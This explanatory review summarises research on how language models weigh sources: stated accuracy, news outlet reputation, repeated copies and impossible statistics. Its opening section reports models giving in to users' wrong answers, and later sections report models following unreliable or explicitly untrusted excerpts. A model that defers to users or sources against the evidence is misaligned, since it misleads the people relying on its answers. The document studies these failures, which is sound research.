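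Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to a user, and estimated which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) contributed most to those answers and least to ordinary ones. They then set 1,000 of these weights, out of the model's billions, to zero. The models gave in to users less, and their scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and coding hardly changed.

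None of the 512 cases involved an outside source, yet the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. In Llama, a reliable source's effect on the log-odds of the answer it asserted fell by 53% when the answer was right and by 40% when it was wrong. In Qwen, the effect fell by 25% and 36%, respectively. The change therefore didn't consistently preserve useful corrections. Setting random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect on how often the models gave in to users.

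When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection. A search based on trivia questions matched about 1%, while repeating the original search with fresh examples matched 70% to 85%. The mechanisms for following users and following sources therefore overlap only partly, so training might reduce one without the other. Shapira and colleagues call for such training but don't offer a method.

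### How much the percentage matters

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) gives figures for each stated accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra used 1,000 questions in each of five languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu). For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and used it in every misleading version.

Their *switch rate* is the share of questions on which a model changed from the correct answer to the specific wrong option that the source had named. The denominator includes only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and in a valid form with it.

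| Model | 20% accurate source | 50% accurate source | 90% accurate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the source's stated accuracy, although Claude treated 20% and 50% alike. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded to it. GPT-5.4 rarely changed its answer for any source, while Qwen changed more than a quarter of its correct answers even when the source was usually wrong.

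The smallest rates may be partly noise. Ravikiran and Vohra also ran a version with a harmless extra sentence in place of the hint, but don't report how often it moved a model to the same wrong option. They had the models answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the rates may differ for models that reason before answering.

### When a model should give up its answer

The experimenters knew the source was wrong and the models didn't, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking with GPT-5.4 the best at 90% and Gemma the worst. Shapira and colleagues argue, much as Kubsch does about human readers, that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time.

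Suppose a question has ten options, as most in MMLU-Pro do. A model assigns its preferred answer a 60% probability and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, about 4.4% each. A source that is right 90% of the time names one of those nine. If the source's errors are also spread evenly across the wrong options, it names a given option 90% of the time when that option is right and 1.1% of the time when another option is right. The source's claim therefore multiplies the odds of the named option against the model's original answer by 81. This makes the named option six times as likely as the original answer, with a probability of about 79%, so the model should switch to it.

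Under these assumptions, a model should switch to the source's answer when the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, regardless of the number of options. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model should keep its own answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

By that standard, Gemma's jump to 58.6% may be about right. GPT-5.4 got only 46% of all the questions right without a hint, about half the stated accuracy of the source. Its 9.6% would be correct only if it had been more than 90% sure of nearly every question it got right. That is possible if the model can reliably tell which of its answers are right, but Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence. GPT-5.4's apparent resistance to misinformation may instead be a failure to give the source enough weight.

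A model has two good reasons to switch less often. First, the percentage is unverified, because anybody can write that a source is right 90% of the time. If there is an even chance that the figure is genuine, and the source otherwise guesses among the ten options, its expected accuracy is 50%, so a model that is 60% sure should keep its answer. Second, the source's errors may fall mostly on tempting options. If all of them fell on the most tempting one, an endorsement of that option would favour it over the model's answer by a factor of 9, compared with 81 if the errors were spread evenly. This matters for Shapira and colleagues' experiment, where the source always backed a tempting option.

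Neither argument justifies Qwen's switching. A source that is right 20% of the time does slightly better than guessing among ten options, so its answer is weak evidence, but a model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is below 20%. Qwen's confidence was probably that low on only a few of the questions it answered correctly.

These tests measure only what happens when the source disagrees with the model, so their switch rates can't show whether it treats agreeing advice differently. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's confidence after receiving advice of stated accuracy with the confidence an ideal Bayesian observer would have. The model came closer to the ideal when the advice agreed with its first answer, and it gave opposing advice too much weight.

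### Sources at chance and below

The reason to trust a source that is right 90% of the time doesn't apply to one that does no better than chance. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this on four-option questions in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. The prompt gave the choice and accuracy of an "independent predictor", and stated that when the predictor was wrong, it was equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options.

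Suppose a model gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the predictor, which is right 25% of the time, picks A. When A is right, the predictor picks it 25% of the time. When B, C or D is right, the predictor errs 75% of the time and, if its errors are spread evenly, picks A in a third of those cases, which is also 25% overall. The prediction is therefore no evidence about the answer, and the model should leave all four probabilities unchanged.

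A predictor with an accuracy of 0% is more useful. It never names the right option, so if it names A, A must be wrong. The probability of A should fall to zero, and the others should rise proportionally, to 50%, 33% and 17%.

Guo and colleagues tested two small models that reason before answering, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5-2B, on 200 questions each. They ran each question 200 times at each stated accuracy and counted how often the model chose the option the predictor named. Without a prediction, both models chose that option about 49% of the time on average. When the predictor's stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance, Gemma chose it 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. When the stated accuracy was 0%, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%. Both models should have chosen it 49% of the time at 25% accuracy and never at 0%.

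If a predictor has accuracy r, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the option it names by 3r/(1 − r). The next table compares this factor with the one by which each model's odds typically changed, calculated from Guo and colleagues' average shifts in log-odds.

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 15 |
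| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

When told that a source was right 95% of the time, Qwen adjusted its belief by almost exactly the right amount. But it adjusted its belief too much for a source that was no better than chance, by as much as it should have for one that was right 83% of the time. An experiment that tested only highly accurate sources would have missed this error. Gemma treated all sources much the same, so it trusted unreliable sources far too much and reliable ones far too little.

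Most of this movement is deference to the prompt rather than transfer. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the factor for Gemma grew only from 4.5 to 6.8, though it should have grown about 360-fold. In another set of questions, Guo and colleagues replaced the predictor with the user's dog, and Gemma's odds rose by a factor of 8, about as much as they had with a predictor that was never wrong.

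Both models became less likely to choose A when told that a professor thought the answer was *not* A. But they failed to infer that an option was wrong when an always-wrong predictor endorsed it. Even a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved them slightly towards the option it named.

Warning models not to trust a source reduced its influence but did not eliminate it. Guo and colleagues put a professor's answer inside a mock page from a question-and-answer site, much as a RAG system would. The professor's endorsement multiplied the odds of the model giving that answer by about 37 in Gemma and 39 in Qwen. When the models were warned that the excerpt was untrusted and that they should not rely on its answer, the endorsement still multiplied the odds by about 8 in Gemma and 6 in Qwen.

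Training may teach models to follow uninformative sources. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task until it correctly ignored an uninformative source. They then rewarded it for choosing whatever option a source named. It began to follow the uninformative source too, though it still followed an informative one more. This shows one way the habit could arise, but it doesn't show that Gemma and Qwen acquired it this way.

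Both models have only a few billion parameters, and larger models probably do better. When told the source was right 20% of the time, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their answers on only 7.4% and 2.6% of the questions they had got right. But the switch rate misses any shift in belief too small to change the answer.

### How much evidence is behind the percentage

A stated accuracy of 90% also leaves out how many claims were checked. By the rule in the first section, a source that got 9 of 10 claims right has an expected accuracy of 83% on its next claim, while one that got 900 of 1,000 right has an expected accuracy of 90%. A few new mistakes should lower the first source's expected accuracy much more than the second's. To make these estimates correctly, a model has to keep track of the number of claims checked as well as the percentage.

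Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models do this with coin tosses. They gave a model the results of 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarized as totals, and asked for an estimate. Then they added 16 new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. An estimate based on 64 tosses should move about a fifth of the way towards the new results. If it moves about two thirds of the way, the model is giving the 64 old tosses the weight of only about 9.

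Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters counted 64 tosses as between 20 and 53 when the tosses were written out, and as between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues argue that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and estimate its strength again each time from the text they are given.

The wording of the question also mattered. In another version, a source stated the coin's probability of heads. Qwen3-32B gave the source's word as much weight as 77 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but only as much as 5.5 tosses when asked how likely heads was on the next toss. The two questions have the same answer, so the evidence should count equally in both.

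Li and colleagues also varied whether the source's past reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A careful reader should discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon it sooner when new tosses contradict it. Of the six models they tested this way, only Qwen3-32B did both. After 16 new tosses, it kept 83% of its reliance on the better source and 45% of its reliance on the worse one.

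Even Qwen3-32B trusted the source too much at first. If a source is right 55% of the time and otherwise uninformative, a reader's estimate should move 0.55 points for every point of difference in what the source says. Qwen3-32B's estimate moved 0.82 points, and Gemma-3-27B's moved a full point, as if the source were never wrong.

Reasoning largely solved the problem with the coin. When three of the open models reasoned, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, however the prompt presented them. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full list. But this method works only when the prompt contains totals, and a statement like "correct 90% of the time" doesn't include any.

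## Real news outlets and their reputations

Outside such experiments, a model usually sees only an outlet's name, such as Reuters or the *National Enquirer*, rather than a log or percentage, so its information about the outlet's reputation has to come from training. A reputation is like a track record that other people have already summarized. If models rely on it heavily, a trusted name could be enough for a model to include a false claim in its answer.

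Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured how much weight 13 models gave to the names of real news sites and found that the names made almost no difference (*Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, July 2026).

### One trial

The Learn2Discern benchmark has 4,248 questions with numerical answers. Some come from trivia collections and people's web searches, and others from survey and World Bank figures that a model is unlikely to have memorised. One question is what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. If the true figure were 30 and the model answered 40, its prior would be 40.

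Ashkinaze and colleagues then multiply the true figure by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, which here gives a claim of 10, 15, 30, 60 or 90. They tell the model that one of 132 news sites "said the answer is 60", for example, and ask it for a revised number.

The experimenters assigned the claims to sites that had never made them. They did this regardless of accuracy, so a respected newspaper was as likely as a fringe site to be given an implausible number. They took 22 sites from each of six groups, one for each combination of three popularity levels and high or low reliability. The reliability scores are based on several organizations' ratings.

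Write P₁ for the model's prior, P₂ for its revised answer, C for the claim, T for the truth and R for the outlet's reliability score. The two main measures are:

- source discernment: ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, R)
- truth discernment: ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, |P₁ − T| − |C − T|)

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when they have opposite orders, and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. A model has good source discernment if it changes its answer more for more reliable outlets. Suppose outlets with reliability scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 each give the figure 60, and the model's answer moves from 40 to 58, 45, 52 and 41 respectively. The changes are 18, 5, 12 and 1. Only the middle two are out of order, so the source discernment is 0.8.

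Truth discernment compares how far the model moves from its prior with how much closer the claim is to the truth than the prior is. The true answer here is 30, so the prior of 40 is off by 10. A claim of 30 is correct, an improvement of 10, while a claim of 60 is off by 30, an improvement of −20. The model should therefore move further for the claim of 30.

This second measure has an awkward property. Imagine a model that always goes halfway to the claim, whatever it is.

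| Claim | Improvement on the prior | Change if the model goes halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 15 |
| 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 60 | −20 | 10 |
| 90 | −50 | 25 |

This model treats every claim alike, but its truth discernment is −0.7 because the wildest claims are furthest from its prior and change its estimate most. If its prior had been 90, the same behavior would have scored 0.6. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to the truth, and a negative score may only mean that it changes its estimates a lot whatever the source.

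### Almost no effect of reputation

The full experiment had about 670,000 trials. For eight of the 13 models, the table shows the share of trials in which the model kept a correct answer when an outlet contradicted it.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
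| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

No model had a source discernment above 0.06. This could be partly because the correlation mixes very different questions. A change of 5 is enormous for the number of legs on a bird but modest for a percentage, and this variation could hide a real effect of the outlet.

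A second measure avoids the problem by comparing two outlets that made the same claim about the same question. The models moved further for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ties count as half, which pulls the figure towards 50%, and they must be common because models often didn't move at all. But even if 60% of comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the models moved further for the more reliable outlet in only 55% of the rest.

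An ideal reader wouldn't score a perfect 1 on source discernment either, because how far to shift an answer also depends on how sure you are of it and how absurd the claim is. A newspaper's rating mostly reflects its news reporting, which may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its figures for Angolan classrooms in 1984. Learn2Discern lacks the Bayesian benchmark that stated accuracy percentages make possible, so we can't say exactly how much weight the models should have given each outlet's name, but it was probably more than they did. When Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 144 American chatbot users, 96% agreed that a chatbot should shift its answer further for a more reliable source.

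The models responded about twice as strongly to an outlet's popularity as to its reliability, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Both effects are tiny, since even the larger correlation accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in rank.

Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment and kept more of their correct answers. Their source discernment did not improve consistently, rising from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then falling in GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect numbers that don't fit what it has learned, whereas judging an outlet requires facts about that outlet, which training may not supply. None of the 13 models is newer than GPT-5, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

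Truth discernment also depends on knowledge. The models made the best use of outside claims on the kinds of questions they already answered well (the correlation was 0.58). This is unfortunate because a source's reputation is most useful when the reader doesn't know the answer.

### Knowing a reputation without using it

To test whether the models rated the outlets inaccurately or failed to use their own ratings, Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a version in which the model first rated the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 and then revised its answer. They instructed it to update significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for unreliable ones.

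The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many outlets. Source discernment in this version was 0.089 measured against the reference scores and 0.46 measured against the models' own ratings. The models' answers followed their own ratings to some extent, but far from consistently, even with explicit instructions.

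The 0.46 may also overstate how well the models did. They rated the outlet after reading its claim, so a model that found the number absurd could have rated the outlet low for that reason and kept its belief unchanged. The claim would then have made the source seem less reliable, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, and the rating would match the size of the change in belief without having caused it.

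Other instructions had mixed effects. Asking models to reason step by step improved two measures related to truth. Asking them to first consider whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but also made models update too much in general and abandon more correct answers.

The low scores might reflect a reasonable discounting of hearsay. Anyone could type "Reuters said the answer is 60", so a model might give such statements little weight whichever outlet they name. To test this, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other wordings on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, with 2,000 trials for each model and wording. In one, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified what the outlet said. In the other, they presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed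 between 0.00 and 0.04 and was never reliably different from zero. The samples were large enough to rule out a value much above 0.08, so doubts about hearsay don't seem to explain the result. The search result was only one line long, though, so the finding may not extend to full articles.

### Rating an outlet from its masthead

Models can strongly prefer some named outlets over others when asked about the outlets themselves. Liao and Cao (2026, *Brand-as-Memory*) showed screenshots of news articles, identical except for the masthead, to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They asked each model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

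In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" ranged from about 99.8% for the *New York Times* to 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The order of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news organizations. That is much higher than the 0.41 in Learn2Discern, but Liao and Cao chose well-known outlets, four highly regarded and four tabloids, while Learn2Discern includes many obscure sites.

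Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the article. One version named its sources and cited public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The masthead affected the credibility rating about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. A badly sourced article under a respected masthead still got a "yes" probability of roughly 83%, compared with 27% for a well-sourced article under a tabloid masthead.

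They regard this as a failure, but they asked the model about the news source, so its answer should depend heavily on the outlet's name. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet's name. Their experiment is good evidence that models know the reputations of famous outlets, but weaker evidence that those reputations make models accept false claims, because they didn't ask whether any particular claim in the article was true.

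### How training can teach a model whom to trust

Earlier experiments had shown that models can learn during training which sources are reliable. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on text in which two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. For 40 of the 60 chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. When those descriptions agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave TechNews's version for the other 20 chatbots 92% of the time.

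In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in October 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues addressed the question of transfer more directly. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a small model on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one standing for a reliable source and the other for an unreliable one. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, so the model could learn which source was usually right.

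The model later absorbed new statements from the reliable source more readily. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the other source wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's *false* statements more than the other source's true ones, even though some of the questions and answers it had trained on contradicted those false statements. This looks like laundering, because the source's good record led the model to learn false claims. But these were artificial sources with consistent labels and very clear records. In ordinary training text, popularity is easy to pick up and reliability is much harder to work out. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

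### A clear order of trust among invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The models consistently favored information from government agencies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. At first sight, this contradicts the Learn2Discern results.

Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. Schuster and colleagues first measured the probability of each answer with no sources given, then credited the tables to different invented sources and measured how the probabilities changed. They showed each pair of tables in both orders because models tend to favor one position.

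None of the 13 models had contradictory preferences. If a model ranked agencies above newspapers and newspapers above individuals, it also ranked agencies above individuals. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The same number still ranked the sources in the overall order when allowed to answer that the question couldn't be settled.

The two experiments mostly measure different things. A model that has no information about Sarah Kim has no prior about her nationality, and both versions are equally plausible, so only the source can favor one over the other. In Learn2Discern, the model has just given its own answer and the claim may be three times too large, which can easily outweigh the outlet's name.

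The names alone show that a civil registry is more official than "@GrantedMortal7505", but Learn2Discern compares one news site with another, so the model has to recall which has the better reputation. A model that always favored newspapers over strangers could still do badly at that.

Finally, Schuster and colleagues measured small changes in probability, and a model can consistently prefer one source by only a small margin. In Gemma-3-4B, crediting one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user shifted the probability by only 3.4 points in favor of the agency. A shift that small would seldom change a written answer. An experiment that attributed conflicting facts about invented people to the 132 real news sites would show which of these differences matters most.

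The two studies do agree about popularity. All of Schuster and colleagues' models favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The stated preference was usually stronger than the one the models had shown in their answers, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the stated preference was reversed.

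### Repetition beats reputation

The order of trust was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting version from social media, and presented the social media version in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference | Version the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
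| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

A second user who reaches the same conclusion independently adds evidence for it, but a second copy from the same user doesn't. The models nevertheless gave a lot of weight to the extra copy and little to the extra user. Telling them to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training of Gemma-3-4B, together with an instruction to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition by 78%.

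Real web pages seldom repeat each other word for word, but reworded copies have a similar effect to exact ones. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages. For each question, Naphade gave models up to ten passages that opposed their first answer. These either came from different documents or were rewordings of a single one.

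| Model | Changed its answer, different documents | Changed its answer, one document reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In Llama, different documents had more effect than rewordings when there were only one or two passages, but the rewordings overtook them as the number grew. Repetition may not fully explain this, because GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and they were probably easier to read than raw web text. One of the documents opposing the claim that diamond mining helps local economies was an entry from a list of references.

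The advantage of rewording shrank when the model began with one passage on each side, and in Llama, different documents then had more influence than reworded ones. Naphade removed the source names, so GroupQA supports the finding about repetition but can't show whether a good reputation would have offset the effect of repetition.

### When real outlets disagree

Fact-checking is a more practical test because the conflicts between sources are real. For the CONFACT dataset in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues collected 611 claims for which a Google search returned both supporting and refuting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that he called the story fake.

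About 80% of the claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would have been right that often. Taking a majority vote among the retrieved passages did hardly any better. The table below therefore uses the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims. Always answering "no" would score about 44 out of 100 by this measure. Ge and colleagues tried using Media Bias/Fact Check's descriptions of the outlets at different stages.

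| Use of the outlet's reputation | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from outlets with low credibility | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages from credible outlets higher | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Show the description beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Showing the model the descriptions while it wrote its answer improved results by about two points. Using credibility to rank passages made results worse, perhaps because the most credible outlet doesn't always have the most relevant passage. In their text, Ge and colleagues report larger improvements, but those don't appear when each method is compared with and without the descriptions. Systems that build reliability scores into retrieval more thoroughly may do better.

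The small gain fits the Learn2Discern finding that models apply reputation weakly even when they are given it. Reputation may also not be very decisive in these disputes, since an unreliable outlet can be right and a good one can repeat a false report. The human annotators who helped build CONFACT also struggled, and trusted about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

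### What weak use of reputation means for a false claim

An outlet's reputation can make a model believe a claim only if the model gives weight to that reputation. The Learn2Discern models gave it so little weight that a respected outlet's name could have done little to make them believe a false number. Yet when an outlet contradicted a correct answer, the models changed that answer about 28% of the time. The outlet's reliability can explain very little of this, and the models were probably unsure of their answers or deferred to whatever the prompt contained.

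If a model ignores reputation, a fringe site can therefore mislead it about as easily as a respected newspaper can. Models like these might hardly change their answers if the hearing-loss claim from the first section moved from an obscure website to a famous one. Repeating the claim in different words might sway them more.

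## Impossible statistics inside a credible report

A report that describes a large sample and a sensible method sounds trustworthy even to a reader who doesn't know its author. Pradhan and Goley tested how much of this trust remains when the report also contains an impossible statistic.

Their experiment reverses the situation on the drug page, where nearly all the claims a reader could check were correct. Here, the target claim is still unverifiable, but a figure printed next to it is wrong, and a careful reader can work that out. The error should lower trust in the target claim, or at least not raise it.

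### Four conflicting estimates

Each prompt is a workplace chat in which four sources disagree and somebody asks the AI assistant for a single best estimate. In one set of chats, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a company called Aurex retains. A partner at the firm offers a hunch, a colleague passes on figures from a bank and another company, and an analyst reports the result of a model. In another set, the question is how many dollars of sales each dollar of advertising brought in, and in a third, it is what share of a county's population has an infection.

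Pradhan and Goley wrote the analyst's message in six versions.

| Version | Example from the retention chats |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model" gives 75% |
| Sound method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
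| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, with a measure of how well the model fits |

They also varied which sources agreed with each other and ran over a million trials. The six main models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

### Which of the figures are impossible?

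A 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p*, measured on *n* cases, extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate. With a proportion of 0.75 and 2,400 accounts, that is 1.96 × 0.0088, or 1.7 percentage points. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of about 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow. Since precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

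The marketing figure is less clearly wrong. The analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. Pradhan and Goley consider this unreachable because there are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven. A permutation test compares the actual result with the result under every possible split, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.00029.

But the analyst never mentions a permutation test. According to *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024), the two most common models for regional experiments are regressions, which have no such lower limit on the p-value. The analyst also reports a return of 4.2 dollars, with an interval of 3.1 to 5.3. If that interval came from an ordinary t-test on 14 regions, the p-value against a return of 1 dollar would be about 0.00004, which is very close to the "impossible"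 value and far from the 0.006 in the "valid" version.

In the public health chats, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical cases. Pradhan and Goley argue that measurement noise limits such correlations to about 0.75, and that the highest published value is about 0.87. But *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot* reports 0.99 for ten-day averages at one hospital, and *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* reports 0.925 at a school campus. A value of 0.97 across eight treatment plants is still hard to believe but not impossible, so only the retention chats contain a figure that is certainly wrong.

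### How far the models followed the analyst

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources' figures. The score is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one chat, the analyst claimed 49% retention, with an interval of 48.97–49.03%, while the other sources gave 85%, 82% and 80%. Sonnet called the interval suspicious but still estimated retention at around 52–55%. An estimate of 55% gives an SPI of (55 − 82.3)/(49 − 82.3), or 0.82.

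When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, a claim backed by a sound method and valid statistics scored 0.45 higher on average than a bare claim. Unsuitable methods had little effect, so technical language alone wasn't enough to produce this increase. Adding valid statistics to the description of the method made the claim somewhat more influential, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much effect.

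To test whether the models found the analyst credible or were only drawn to a precise number, Pradhan and Goley asked them which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of trials when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim.

These figures combine all three subjects. The next table covers only retention and shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate. A model that weighted all four equally would give the analyst a 25% share.

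| Model | Sound method only | With impossible statistics | With valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 51% | 65% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should find impossible statistics no more credible than no statistics at all. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 came close to this standard, giving the impossible interval almost no credit. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave it more than half the credit they gave a valid interval.

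Opus chose the analyst as the most credible source in 94% of retention trials when the message described only the method, but in 52% when it included the impossible interval. Including the interval raised the figure from 51% to 76% in Haiku and from 18% to 39% in Qwen.

In the marketing and public health chats, the "impossible" figures influenced all six models at least as much as the valid ones did. Most of the apparent failure comes from these two subjects, where the figures are also open to dispute. The shares include chats where other sources sided with the analyst, so they can't be compared directly with the 74%. But they suggest a large difference between subjects that the average doesn't show.

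### Noticing the error and still trusting the analyst

To test whether the models could recognise the errors, Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so a review counted only if it named the specific flaw. Another model then read five of the models' reasoning from the original chats, as GPT-5.4's was not available.

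| | Retention | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the flaw when reviewing the message alone | 95–100% | 0–23% | 75–97%, but 20% for GPT-5.4 |
| Questioned the figure when estimating from the chat | 12–29% | 1–5% | 1–6% |
| Still endorsed the analyst after questioning it | 48–77% | 84–96% | 32–96% |

Qwen, for example, wrote that the retention interval seemed "almost too precise" but adopted the analyst's figure exactly, "assuming it's correct". Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, then cited it as a reason to trust the analyst.

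So most of the models could identify the flaw, at least for retention and public health, but rarely did unless asked to look for one. The marketing results don't support that conclusion, because the models seldom identified the flaw even when asked.

The reason they didn't use the ability is less clear. Unlike the chat, the review contained a single source and asked for criticism instead of an estimate. A model might overlook the interval in the chat because there are three other sources to consider, or because nobody asked it to check. Asking for an estimate from the analyst's message alone, or for a review of the whole chat, would help separate these explanations.

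A model may also discount a figure more than its written reasoning shows. Opus questioned the retention interval in 15% of cases and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those, so it questioned the interval without endorsing the analyst in only about 5% of all cases. Yet the analyst's average influence was no higher than with no statistics, so Opus seems to have discounted the interval more often than it openly rejected it.

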